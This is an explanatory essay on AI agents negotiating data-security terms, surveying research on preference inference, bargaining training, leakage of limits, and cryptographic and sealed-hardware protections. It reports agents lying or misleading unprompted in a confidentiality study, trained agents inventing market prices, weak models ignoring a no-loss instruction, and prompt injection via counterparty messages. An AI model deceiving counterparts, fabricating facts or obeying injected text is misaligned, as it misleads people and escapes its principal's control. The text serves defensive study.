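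Many of the errors seem to come from projection, or assuming that others want what you want. To test for this, Li and colleagues gave an outside reader the same transcript twice and changed only the reader's own table of points. The reader identified a party's top priority 66.6% of the time when the table matched that party's priorities, but only 51.6% of the time with an inverse table. Rewriting the party's messages in a firmer or softer tone made a difference of only 5.3 percentage points, and calling the party senior or junior made none.

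In the clinic's case, a laboratory agent that cares most about retention would tend to conclude that the clinic does too. It might then bargain hardest over the 30 days, even though the clinic is willing to trade them, and give too little attention to the encryption, which the clinic won't trade.

The model did better at the seemingly harder task of predicting, on behalf of one side, what the other side believed about the first side's priorities. Its predictions matched the other side's reported belief 72.5% of the time, although that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that agents follow the conversation better than they infer what the other side wants. They may be right, but the same model answered for both sides, so it was partly predicting its own reading of the same text.

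A more disciplined method is to keep a list of hypotheses about the other side and update their probabilities after each message. Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-4.1 in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*. Each hypothesis is a set of weights the other side might place on the issues. The language model turns a statement such as "retention matters most to us" into a structured signal, and the program sets the probability of that signal under each hypothesis equal to the weight that hypothesis gives retention. The program scores offers separately, assuming that the other side starts with high demands and gradually concedes. It then uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the hypotheses from both the statements and the offers.

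Suppose the clinic's agent considers two hypotheses about the laboratory equally likely. Under the retention hypothesis, the laboratory gives retention a weight of 0.6. Under the access hypothesis, it gives access to individual records 0.6 and retention 0.2. The laboratory says that retention matters most. That statement is three times as likely under the retention hypothesis, so the probability of that hypothesis rises to 75%. The laboratory then offers to cut retention to 45 days in return for two more fields per record. If that offer is four times as likely from a party that mainly wants access, it outweighs the statement, and the probability of the retention hypothesis falls to 43%.

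Konishi and colleagues tested the method on a dispute between six parties over a sports facility, in which only 3 of 720 possible deals suited everyone. Over 500 runs, agents without the method reached one of those deals 37% of the time. The rate rose to 56% when all six tracked each other's offers, and to 62% when they also tracked statements, so tracking offers accounted for most of the improvement. When the language model estimated everyone's scores directly, without Bayesian updating, the rate was 32%, lower than without the method.

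The method assumes that statements are broadly truthful, which in Crawford and Sobel's terms means a bias close to zero. That is reasonable in a research network whose members know each other. In an open environment, a counterparty could mislead the agent by repeating a false priority, so the agent would do better to give statements less weight or none. Konishi and colleagues suggest adding a reliability score that falls when a party's offers contradict its statements.

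### Predicting how it will respond

The laboratory may know that the clinic prefers 30 days to 60 without knowing whether it would accept 60 days in exchange for fewer fields per record. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured these two kinds of knowledge separately in a small, 4-billion-parameter model. Before training, the model inferred the other side's preferences with 62% accuracy and predicted its next action with about 54%. The researchers then trained versions of the model on demonstrations that spelled out both kinds of reasoning. The versions that predicted actions better also negotiated better, but accuracy about preferences had little relation to results. This correlation among related models doesn't prove that better prediction caused the better deals, but it fits what the other experiments found.

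A prompt that required the small model to infer the other side's preferences, act, and then anticipate the response lowered its average score across four games from 0.454 to 0.353. Training the model on examples of the same reasoning raised the score to 0.546, compared with 0.500 for training on the actions alone.

An agent can also learn from a counterparty's past behavior. In *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tried to predict whether an unfamiliar agent would accept an offer and, if not, what it would propose instead. They trained their predictor on games between 13 leading language models and tested it on 91 agents students had built for a competition, with different prompts and fallback rules. For each new agent, the predictor also received a few complete games the agent had already played.

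This worked better than asking a large language model to make a forecast from the same games. Part of the gain came from a small language model that read the state of play and the dialogue. The researchers discarded its answer and fed its internal activations to a statistical model designed for tables. With 16 earlier games per agent, the activations cut the error in predicting bargaining offers by 14%. The clinic's agent could do something similar if a research network kept records of its members' negotiations. Two agents that have just met online would have no earlier games to learn from.

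Without a history, an agent can still design an offer so that it learns something from the response, which economists call screening. The clinic might let the laboratory choose between 90 days with few fields per record and 30 days with more fields. A laboratory that needs time for a replication would take the 90 days, while one that had asked for 90 days only as a bargaining position would probably take the fields. The laboratory gives up either time or fields, so the clinic learns more from its choice than it would from a statement.

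Language models don't seem to reason well about the other side's incentives unprompted. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) had agents negotiate a supply contract in which only the buyer knew whether demand would average 80 units or 40. It compares 9,840 negotiations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, with the game's theoretical solution. In that solution, a seller who goes first makes an offer that only a high-demand buyer would accept. A low-demand buyer would make a counteroffer, so the seller would learn which kind it faced. The sellers instead opened with 60.5 units on average, almost exactly halfway between the two demand levels.

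The buyers better understood the value of their private information. Liang and Xu estimated from the agents' written reasoning that high-demand buyers posed as low-demand ones in 13.8% of turns on average. Low-demand buyers, who had nothing to gain by it, posed as high-demand ones in only 1.3%. But the high-demand buyers bluffed least when they were impatient, when they should have bluffed most according to the theory. They seem to have recognised the incentive to bluff without working out when it was strongest.

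### Turning knowledge into better offers

The clearest way to test whether agents can use knowledge of the other side's incentives is to give it to them. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the model Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car, with ten terms that included price, delivery date, warranty and interior. In some conditions, an agent's prompt contained a ranked list of the other side's priorities and advice to demand something in return for each. Each condition had 100 trials. In the table, 0 is the point at which an agent would rather walk away and 1 is its ideal deal.

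| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Giving the seller a list of the buyer's priorities helped the buyer. The seller described these priorities accurately in its written reasoning, but used them mainly to please the buyer, often without getting a better result on any of its own priorities. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers that conceded on the model or the interior got almost the same price as those that did not.

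The prompts may partly explain the sellers' concessions, since both agents were told that "making a deal is important" and that any deal above the walk-away point beat no deal. But the buyers had the same instructions and conceded much less. When Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, the sellers again made concessions without compensation. This time the buyers were accommodating too, so their firmness seems to depend on the model.

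Across 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price closely followed the first price anyone mentioned and was only weakly related to how much either side cared about price. The agents chose their own opening prices, so this doesn't prove that the opening price caused the result. If it did, the retention period could depend on whether the clinic or the laboratory spoke first. An opening proposal of 90 days might lead to a longer period than one of 30, even with the same principals and needs. A program that computed the Nash bargaining solution from both sides' scores would avoid this because it has no opening offer.

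As a remedy, Cosentino and colleagues also had agents fill in a template before each offer, stating what they would give and what they wanted in return. The deals came no closer to being efficient, and among agents who knew each other's priorities, failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%. In one negotiation that used the template, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for $7,000 for its old car. The seller responded by offering free accessories if the trade-in price went back to $5,000. Each proposal made sense alone, but the seller's rejected the higher trade-in price and ignored the down payment.

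In the negotiations that Li and colleagues ran, the agents agreed 96.2% of the time but lost 20.5% of the combined value available to the two sides. Both sides wanted the same outcome on one of the five terms and only had to notice this, but 76.6% of deals did not include that outcome. Choosing at random among the packages that both sides would accept would have missed it about 75% of the time and lost 24.1% of the value, so negotiating achieved fairly little. Allowing the agents to lie did not clearly change the loss, which was 19.5% when they had to describe their priorities honestly and 21.6% when they did not have to.

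The clinic wants to remove patients' names, and the laboratory might well share that interest, because it has no use for the names and would rather not be responsible for them. An agent that assumed a conflict might offer to give up the names as a concession and ask for something in return, or it might fail to settle the point.

The supply-chain agents did much better, capturing 95.4% of the available value, possibly because they had so little to infer. The contract had two terms, and the prompt gave both sides' profit formulas, so a seller didn't know only the buyer's demand. Information also helped in the car negotiations when both sides had it, raising the combined score from 1.096 to 1.148. Principals who want efficient deals therefore have some reason to let their agents exchange priorities, though an agent may lose by revealing its own.

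Free-form conversation added little in the supply-chain game. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, agreement fell from 98.9% to 96.4% and the share of value captured fell from 95.4% to 92.8%. The agents also tended to split the gains more evenly than the theory predicts. An impatient buyer facing a patient seller should have received about 13% of the gains but got 40%, while a patient buyer facing an impatient seller should have received about 91% but got 71%. So the agents responded to the other side's weak position but exploited it less than they could have. This tendency to meet in the middle is harmless when both opening demands are reasonable, but a counterparty could benefit from it by starting with an extreme demand on access or retention.

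### Stronger and weaker agents

Stronger models bargain better in some of these experiments, and people may not notice when theirs is the weaker one. *Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set up for 69 of its employees in December 2025. An AI agent interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents then traded on their behalf with no human involvement. In the version where the employees actually exchanged the goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

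Anthropic ran three more versions for comparison. In two of the four versions, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Employees with Opus completed about two more deals than those with Haiku. The average price was about $20, and for the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

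The employees rated the fairness of their deals at 4.05 with Opus and 4.06 with Haiku, on a scale where 4 is neutral. They also ranked the results of all four versions without knowing which model had represented them. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed version and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result, a difference that chance could explain. The employees could compare several outcomes for the same goods, but the clinic would see only one shared policy, so it would be even less likely to notice that a better agent could have kept the extract to 45 days.

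The stronger model doesn't always win against a model from another company. When Liang and Xu matched different companies' leading models, Gemini-3-Pro took 67% of the gains as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Qwen3-Max, also its company's top model, took only 27% as a seller. A clinic would therefore learn little about its agent by testing it against copies of the same agent, and the clinic may not know which model the laboratory uses.

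The difference between models that matters most for security is whether they follow instructions. Liang and Xu told every agent to reject any contract that would lose money, which is the closest thing in these experiments to a hard limit. With the three weakest models, 19.2% of negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one side, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and zero for the top tier. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 36.2%. The two models with high rates were also the only two without a reasoning mode, which lets a model work through a problem before answering.

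These agents may have miscalculated, skipped the check or disregarded the instruction, and Liang and Xu point out that the principal is equally badly off in each case. They recommend automatically checking both sides' profits before a weaker model signs. The clinic's equivalent is the short program that tests a draft policy against its hard limits. The zero for top models is encouraging, but the agents only had to refuse a bad price. A counterparty that tried to talk them out of the rule would be a harder test.

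### Training agents to bargain

Many of these weaknesses may come from how companies train language models. A helpful assistant agrees easily and volunteers information, and both habits are disadvantages in a negotiation. Hua and colleagues at Microsoft Research therefore trained their small model by trial and error to get good outcomes for its principal. They trained a separate version for each of six games. The table shows the model's scores on a scale from 0 to 1, alongside those of two much larger models.

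| Game | Small model, untrained | Small model, trained | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craigslist (price) | 0.318 | 0.583 | 0.577 | 0.746 |
| Marketplace (price) | 0.174 | 0.838 | 0.727 | 0.985 |
| Calendar (meeting time) | 0.301 | 0.540 | 0.643 | 0.702 |
| Job Interview (five terms) | 0.479 | 0.594 | 0.579 | 0.590 |
| Deal-or-No-Deal (three kinds of item) | 0.583 | 0.656 | 0.663 | 0.665 |
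| CaSiNo (three kinds of supplies) | 0.476 | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.559 |

GPT-5.5, the newest model in any of these experiments, is much better than GPT-5.2 at haggling over a price, but barely better at Job Interview and Deal-or-No-Deal, which test skill at trading one thing for another. Security negotiations resemble these games more than haggling. However, the scoring in these games leaves less room for improvement. In the two games about dividing items, for example, a fair and efficient split already earns at least half the maximum score, and an agent can score much higher only by taking from a competent opponent. AI companies have since released stronger models, so current agents may well do better.

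Training mostly taught the small model not to give in. In one case, a seller listed an item at $275 and the buyer's target was $209. As the buyer, the untrained model opened at $209 and paid the full $275. After training, it opened at $150, turned down $250 and settled at $190. In Calendar, a version trained only on another game scheduled a meeting in 92% of cases but got its principal's best available slot in 16%. Training on Calendar itself lowered the first figure to 74% and raised the second to 38%. An agent for the clinic would also need to be willing to end without a deal.

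After the model studied demonstrations of good bargaining in the Craigslist game, 29.6% of its messages cited market prices or comparable items, up from 3.7%. The game supplied no such information, and Hua and colleagues acknowledge that the model made some of it up. An agent trained this way on security negotiations might invent a regulation or an audit requirement, because that would help it bargain just as an invented price does.

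Skills also carried over unevenly between games. Training on Craigslist raised the Marketplace score from 0.174 to 0.491, but training on Calendar lowered the Job Interview score from 0.479 to 0.311. Practice at haggling over prices may do little to help agents negotiate retention and access, or may even make them worse at it. Developers who build a training game for security policies will have to give a deal that breaks a hard limit a lower score than no deal. Calendar and Marketplace score a failed negotiation as zero, so agents learn that even a poor agreement is no worse than none.

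Writing a better prompt takes less effort than training. For an international competition, 253 people wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) analysed about 120,000 negotiations between these agents over furniture, a lease and a job. Agents with warm, friendly instructions closed more deals, and in the lease and job negotiations this earned them more points overall. Among the negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents earned less and dominant agents earned more. A furniture buyer who walks away gets nothing, so closing the deal matters most. The clinic can often do without a deal, so the result for completed deals is more relevant to its agent.

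In *Project Deal*, by contrast, instructions to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices or sales. That experiment was much smaller and used stronger models. Its participants gave their agents a few remarks about style in a short interview, whereas the competitors wrote and refined whole strategies. Principals can probably influence how an agent bargains, but adding a line to the prompt telling it to be tough may not achieve much.

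### How far this carries over to security terms

None of these experiments involved security terms. Anthropic and Shapira and colleagues studied prices or how to divide a sum of money, while Liang and Xu studied a quantity and a payment. The other experiments covered bundles of ordinary terms, such as warranties, salaries and meeting times.

The findings about bundles seem the most likely to carry over to security policies. Retention, access and the number of fields per record also form a bundle, and neither projection nor concessions made for nothing in return depend on the terms being commercial. Opening numbers could plausibly influence a retention period as they seem to influence a price, but they have less scope to influence a yes-or-no term, such as whether foreign software may run on the laboratory's computers.

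Other results are harder to transfer because the agents in these games knew exactly what each outcome was worth to their principals. The clinic can't reliably estimate the harm of a leak five years from now, so its agent would have to reason about the laboratory's incentives while unsure of its own side's. The laboratory's incentives may also change once it has the data, because it gives something up only when it deletes the data, not when it promises to. In these games, the agreed terms fixed the payoffs, so the agents didn't have to consider whether the other side would keep its promises.

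Every scenario that Li and colleagues built also had an acceptable deal, and Marketplace guaranteed one. An agent that always pushed for agreement could do well in both. In some security negotiations, two hard limits will conflict and the right outcome will be no deal. A test of security agents would need to include such cases without telling the agents which ones they are.

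## What an agent reveals by negotiating

An agent that reveals its security requirements may get a worse deal, as a car buyer's agent may by revealing its top price, but it may also help somebody break in. Suppose the laboratory asks to keep the outdated cipher on its old server. The clinic needs to know about the server to find terms both sides can accept, but anyone else who reads the request learns which machine to attack. Demands can be just as revealing. If the clinic wants extra logging for the records of one ward, an attacker may guess that its best-known patients are there. Seamons, Winslett and Yu (2001) point out in *Limiting the Disclosure of Access Control Policies during Automated Trust Negotiation* that the rules governing access to data can themselves contain information that strangers should not see.

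An agent that reveals nothing, however, will never find the 60-day compromise, and an agent can't take back what it has revealed if the talks fail. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for inventors, who have to describe an idea to sell it, although a buyer who has heard the description no longer needs to pay. The clinic may face a worse problem, because an attacker could open negotiations with dozens of clinics, collect their policies and walk away from all of them.

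The principal has the most control over what its agent states outright. The clinic can tell its agent to demand "current encryption" without naming the product or version it uses. It has less control over what the agent lets slip under questioning, and less still over what others can infer from the agent's offers.

### When the other side asks why

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) tested what agents do when asked for a reason if the true one is confidential. In a simulated company, agents acting for four employees had to divide two tasks among them. Two data scientists, Alice and Carol, had each privately told colleagues that they wanted to avoid Bob, who had harassed them. One of them had to work with him. Their agents could read these private messages. Another agent chaired the discussion and kept asking anyone who refused a task for "the actual obstacle".

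An agent in this position could break the confidence, give a false or misleading reason, refuse to explain and risk blocking the plan, or give in. The main analysis covers seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Of 140 agents, 135 tried to avoid Bob. Among these, 41 made false claims and another 66 misled the others using only true statements, for example by presenting the task they wanted as a chance to learn. Nobody had told the agents to deceive. Only 16 of the 70 runs ended with both tasks properly staffed.

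Taraz and colleagues then varied what the agents' instructions said about confidentiality.

| Confidentiality instruction | Revealed the wish to avoid Bob | Made false claims | Misled with true statements only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 21% | 38% |
| General | 29% | 29% | 47% |
| Strong and specific | 1% | 28% | 41% |

A specific instruction almost stopped this leak, but the agents were somewhat more deceptive than they were with no instruction. The instruction was much less effective at protecting information that the agents did not recognise as secret. Alice had also admitted in private that she was unprepared for one of the tasks, and 16% of agents still revealed such unpreparedness under the strongest instruction. Similarly, the clinic's agent might guard every patient record but mention that nobody monitors the clinic's systems at weekends.

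The agents usually reasoned correctly at the start about what to keep private, but gave it away later when a deadline approached, someone proposed a coin flip, or a colleague asked a direct yes-or-no question. Before posting a message, they tended to check whether it named Bob but overlooked what a reader could infer from it. Some messages called the pairing on a task a "hard constraint", which was enough to identify him. The laboratory could apply similar pressure by saying its offer expires in ten minutes and asking whether the clinic encrypts its backups.

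Inventing a reason is risky too. If the clinic's agent blames a regulation for the 30-day limit, the laboratory may try to get a legal exemption that changes nothing. Telling agents never to lie did not solve the problem. In a comparison under the strong confidentiality instruction, 30 of 100 agents made false claims with that sentence and 28 of 100 without it. Giving the agent an honest answer it can use, such as "this is a hard limit and I can't discuss the reason", may work better. Most of the 28 agents that did not deceive anyone did roughly this. Refusing to explain often left the company's plan unfinished, but the clinic can usually do without a deal.

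Fewer agents made false claims when they ran on one of two closed models, Claude Opus 5 (4 of 20 agents) or GPT-5.6 Sol (2 of 20). But in a variant where a colleague's request offered a convenient excuse, GPT-5.6 Sol presented that movable appointment as fixed in 8 of 10 runs. All these results come from one fictional office, so the percentages may be quite different in a negotiation between organisations.

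### Reading a limit from a series of offers

An agent's offers can reveal its limit even if it answers no questions. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) gives the example of a customer whose agent bids $2,600, $2,850 and $2,950 for health insurance. The increases are shrinking, so the insurer can guess that the customer's limit is close to $3,000. Encrypting the limit doesn't prevent this, because the insurer infers it from the bids.

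The agents in Rani's simulations follow a fixed rule. In round *t* of *T*, the agent offers

*o*ₜ = *s* + (*θ* − *s*)(*t*/*T*)^*α*,

where *s* is its starting point, *θ* is its private limit and *α* sets how early it concedes. Suppose the clinic starts from 30 days, would go to 60, and has three rounds. With *α* = 1, it offers 40, 50 and then 60 days. A laboratory that knows the rule needs only the first offer. The clinic has moved 10 days, which is a third of the way, so its limit must be 60, and the laboratory has no reason to settle for less.

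A counterparty that doesn't know the rule can learn it from past negotiations. Rani trained three standard machine-learning methods on simulated negotiations with limits between $2,000 and $8,000. A guess at an agent's limit counted as correct if it fell within 5% of that range, or about $300. The trained methods were right 82% to 83% of the time, while always guessing the middle would be right about 10% of the time. The rule makes the limit fairly easy to guess because an agent that reaches the last round offers exactly its limit.

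Rani's defence uses differential privacy, which computer scientists developed to publish figures about a group while limiting what anyone can learn about one member. Applied to negotiation, it requires that two similar limits, such as 60 and 61 days, lead to almost the same offers with almost the same probability. More exactly, a randomised policy *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for any two limits *θ* and *θ′* that differ by no more than a chosen distance, and for every set *S* of possible offer sequences,

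Pr[*M*(*θ*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*θ′*) ∈ *S*] + *δ*.

A small *ε* means that an observer learns little. Leaving aside *δ*, a small allowance for exceptions, a sequence can be at most 11% more probable under one limit than under the other when *ε* = 0.1, and at most 2.7 times as probable when *ε* = 1.

To blur its limit, the agent calculates its normal offer and adds a random amount drawn from a bell curve with spread

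*σ*ₜ = *σ*ₘₐₓ(1 − *t*/*T*)^*β*,

where *β* sets how quickly the noise fades. It then cuts back any offer that would go past its limit. The clinic might offer 47, 44 and 59 days instead of 40, 50 and 60. The early offers get the most noise because Rani considers them the most revealing, while the later ones get less so that the noise doesn't spoil a deal that is nearly done.

Rani evaluated the policy on a set of 3,000 synthetic negotiations. The table shows how often each method found the limit.

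| Observer's method | Fixed offers | Randomised offers |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 83.3% | 40.2% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 81.7% | 38.5% |
| Neural network | 83.0% | 32.5% |

Observers' accuracy fell by 43 to 50 percentage points but was still three to four times as high as guessing. An observer that adapted to the noise reached 34.1%, only slightly better than the ordinary neural network. The added privacy reduced agreement from 97.0% to 90.4% and made negotiations take about 43% longer. Rani also reports that utility rose from 0.890 to 0.908, but defines it as the final price divided by the agent's limit. A customer who pays a larger share of their limit has done worse, so the figure shows only that prices changed little.

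The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. Rani's proof assumes that the agent caps its offers at a publicly known ceiling, but in the experiments it capped them at its private limit, and an observer who sees offers pile up at 60 days can guess that this is the limit. In Rani's formula, each round's *ε* is 1 divided by the spread of the noise. The spread in the last round was 0.05, so that round alone has an *ε* of 20, which allows a sequence of offers to be up to 485 million times as probable under one limit as under another. Rani acknowledges that the total *ε* may be large and also relies on the measured drop in accuracy.

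That drop applies to three rounds of bargaining over one number, with an observer who only watches. A laboratory could instead make offers designed to probe the clinic's limit. If the clinic used the same limit with several laboratories, they could also pool their observations and average out much of the noise. Noise can't hide a yes-or-no term, because the clinic will refuse the old cipher every time, although an attacker gains little from learning that it insists on good encryption.

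### Showing credentials a few at a time

Some details are safe to show to a genuine laboratory but not to a stranger. In automated trust negotiation, which Winsborough, Seamons and Jones, in *Automated Trust Negotiation*, developed around 2000, two programs that have never met decide step by step what to show each other. Each holds credentials, which are digitally signed statements from third parties about its owner. Each credential has a condition attached that specifies what the other side must show first. The clinic and the laboratory might proceed as follows:

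1. The laboratory asks to discuss patient data. The clinic replies that it must first see an ethics approval and a recent security audit.
2. The laboratory shows its audit, which lists its weak points, only to registered health providers. It asks the clinic to prove that it is one.
3. The clinic's registration is public, so it sends the certificate at once.
4. The laboratory sends the ethics approval and the audit.
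5. The clinic shows its detailed security policy, which it keeps from laboratories without an audit.

Winsborough and colleagues call this the parsimonious strategy, because each side hands over only what the other has asked for. In their eager strategy, neither side makes requests, and each sends every credential as soon as its condition is met. This is simpler but reveals many credentials irrelevant to the study.

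Winsborough and Li showed in *Safety in Automated Trust Negotiation* (2006) that the requests in the parsimonious strategy can leak information. In their example, a property website asks visitors to prove that they have a low income, which it has no legitimate reason to ask. Bob has a certificate of low income that he shows only to non-profit organisations, so his program asks the site to prove that it is one. Alice has no such certificate and therefore no condition to send, so her negotiation fails. The site can tell from this difference who has a low income, without seeing any certificate. An attacker posing as a clinic could use the same method to find out which laboratories are licensed to store dangerous pathogens.

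Winsborough and Li's remedy is to attach the condition to the subject instead of the certificate. Alice and Bob both refuse to discuss income with anyone but a non-profit organisation, whether or not they have a certificate, so the site gets the same answer from both. This works only if people with nothing to hide also take part. Winsborough and Li therefore suggest that whoever defines a type of credential publish a standard condition for it, which programs can adopt automatically.

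Both sides have to trust the organisations that sign the credentials, and each has to trust the other not to pass on what it sees. An honest laboratory with a valid audit may still have an intruder on its network. If the talks fail at step 5, the clinic still knows what it learned from the audit. Talks can also fail needlessly, for example when each side insists that the other go first. *Privacy enhanced automated trust negotiation*, a Purdue dissertation, addresses this problem. After exchanging credentials, the agents still have to agree on a retention period.

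### Comparing lists without showing them

The clinic may not want to show even a trustworthy laboratory every policy it would accept, because the laboratory would then insist on its own favorite among them. Private set intersection is a cryptographic method that lets two parties find the entries their lists share while hiding the others.

Take the nine policies that combine averages, reduced records or full records with 30, 60 or 90 days. Suppose the clinic would accept averages for any of these periods and reduced records for 30 or 60 days. The laboratory would accept reduced records for 60 or 90 days and full records for any period. Each list has five entries, and only reduced records for 60 days appears on both. One common way to find it has three steps:

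1. Each agent converts its entries into large numbers and scrambles them with a secret key.
2. The agents swap lists, and each scrambles the other's numbers again with its own key.
3. The order of the two scramblings makes no difference, so the shared entry ends up as the same number on both lists. The agents compare the lists and find the match.

The secret keys are essential because, if anyone could repeat the scrambling, the laboratory could scramble all nine policies itself and see which results were on the clinic's list.

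Both sides have to trust the mathematics and the software here, but no outsider. Besides the match, though, the laboratory learns that the clinic rejected the other four policies on its list. A dishonest laboratory could enter all nine policies and learn everything the clinic would accept. As one protection, both sides could sign a promise beforehand to accept any match. The laboratory would then be reluctant to list averages for 30 days, because they are almost useless to it.

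The entries must also match exactly. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) points out that standard methods of this kind cannot match entries by meaning. They would treat "delete all copies" and "erase the data, including backups" as different policies, so the agents need a common vocabulary before they start.

*Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (Roy and Singh, 2026) describes a check with an even smaller result, a yes or no. Before they bargain, two agents check whether their acceptable price ranges overlap, without seeing each other's range. The check takes 120 milliseconds on a fast device. Each later offer comes with a zero-knowledge proof that shows it lies within the sender's range without revealing the range. Roy and Singh leave open what a counterparty could infer from the offers themselves.

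Repeating the yes-or-no check would undo much of its privacy. The laboratory could claim to need at least 45 days, then 68 or 23 depending on the answer, and keep halving the remaining range. Seven checks would be enough to find any limit between 1 and 90 days. The clinic should therefore allow each counterparty only one check, or very few.

### A sealed mediator

A mediator who read both policies could match requirements by meaning and weigh concessions, but both sides would have to trust that person. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, propose a language model for this role. The model could run in a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that seals running code off from the machine's owner. For the clinic and the laboratory, the procedure could be as follows:

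1. The agents agree on a model and a prompt, for example to find the policy with the largest product of gains that breaks neither side's hard limits.
2. They agree on what may go in and what may come out. Here the output could be one of the nine policies or "no deal".
3. Each agent obtains an attestation that the agreed model and prompt are running, then sends its policy in encrypted form.
4. The model reads both policies and returns an answer, and the environment erases everything else.

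The restriction on the output protects the principals even if the model misbehaves. A choice among ten answers conveys at most 3.3 bits of information, far too little to pass on a security policy. With free text, the model could repeat or paraphrase a secret.

Duddu and He built a working version and found that, for this reason, sealing the hardware was not enough. They trained the model to resist questions designed to extract secrets, and added a second model that checks every answer and a third that rewrites any answer containing protected details. The time a model takes also shows how long its answer is, which can reveal how much two lists have in common, so their system always generates the same amount of text and discards the padding.

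The two sides have to trust the hardware maker, the code around the model, and the model itself. They have to trust that the model can do the job and that text hidden in one side's policy can't steer it. Shumailov and colleagues admit that these guarantees are heuristic, whereas cryptographers can prove theirs from stated assumptions. When they asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check solutions to a colouring puzzle, it was right only 35% of the time, although it more often wrote correct code to do the check. Today's models are far stronger, but it still makes sense to let an ordinary program test the hard limits and multiply the scores.

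### Bargaining inside the seal

Stephenson and colleagues put two agents inside the sealed environment instead of one mediator. They call this an NDAI agreement, after the non-disclosure agreements that companies sign before sharing secrets. An inventor's agent describes the invention in full, and an investor's agent evaluates it and makes an offer within a fixed budget. If both accept, the environment releases the invention and the payment. If either withdraws, the environment deletes the whole session. Suppose an invention is worth 100 to the two together and the inventor could earn 40 from it alone. The agents split the extra 60 equally, so the investor pays 70, which is the inventor's 40 plus 30. Without the sealed environment, the inventor would reveal nothing and earn the 40 alone.

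The clinic's agent could likewise explain why it wants 30 days, and the laboratory's agent could disclose the old server. Only the shared policy would leave the environment. Stephenson and colleagues prefer this to proving facts one at a time, because a buyer may not know what to ask. A buyer with proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds may expect a forklift and receive an elephant. The clinic might obtain proof that the laboratory encrypts its disks but not think to ask about its backups.

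Since someone may break the seal, Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several hardware providers, so that *k* of them would have to collude to read it. If each breach is detected with probability *p* and a provider that is caught pays a penalty *C*, they consider a secret safe up to a value of

*kC*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*) / (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With a 50% chance of detection and a penalty of £1 million, the formula gives £1 million for one provider and £21 million for three. It compares the penalty with what a thief would gain, which is the wrong comparison for medical records because the harm to patients may far exceed anything a thief could earn.

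The agents also have to know when they are in a sealed environment. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, an ARIA-funded study, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten models act as an inventor's agent and scored how much they disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The environment was not really sealed, and the researchers varied only the evidence that the agents received.

| What the agent was told | Average disclosure |
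|---|---|
| The environment is not sealed | 0.303 |
| It is sealed, with no evidence | 0.445 |
| It is sealed, and the attestation passed | 0.468 |
| It is sealed, but the attestation failed | 0.091 |

All ten models disclosed less when the attestation failed. A passing attestation had mixed effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.237 to 0.640, while GPT-4o disclosed much less than it had when simply told that the conversation was sealed. More worryingly, that claim alone raised disclosure by almost half, so a hostile counterparty might get secrets just by making it. The clinic could avoid relying on its agent's judgment by keeping the sensitive parts of its policy in a separate program that releases them only after verifying the attestation itself.

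Even a perfect seal can't hide what the agreed policy implies. In the earlier table of scores, reduced records were worth 10 points to the laboratory for 60 days and 13 for 90. If a mediator that maximises the product of the two parties' gains returns 60 days, the laboratory can conclude that 90 days would give the clinic at most 77% of the gain it gets from 60. The laboratory could narrow this range by submitting different scores in further sessions, so the clinic would need to limit how often the same counterparty can run the mediator.

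## Manipulation through natural-language messages

Even an agent that never reveals its own secrets can be manipulated through the messages it reads. An ordinary program stores an incoming offer in a field and compares it with other values. A language model receives the offer as text, along with its principal's instructions, and generates its response from all of it. Markers usually separate the two, and developers train models to give the principal's text priority. But the markers are part of the same stream of text, and the priority is a learned tendency that sometimes fails. The clinic's agent can therefore treat a sentence in the laboratory's offer as an instruction.

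This manipulation may be impossible to detect afterwards. Conventional software can label data with its source and carry the label through every calculation. *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model blends all its input at every layer, so no such label survives. If the clinic's agent suddenly proposes 90 days, its developers can't reliably trace whether the number came from the clinic or the laboratory.

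### Injected instructions, false claims and small steps

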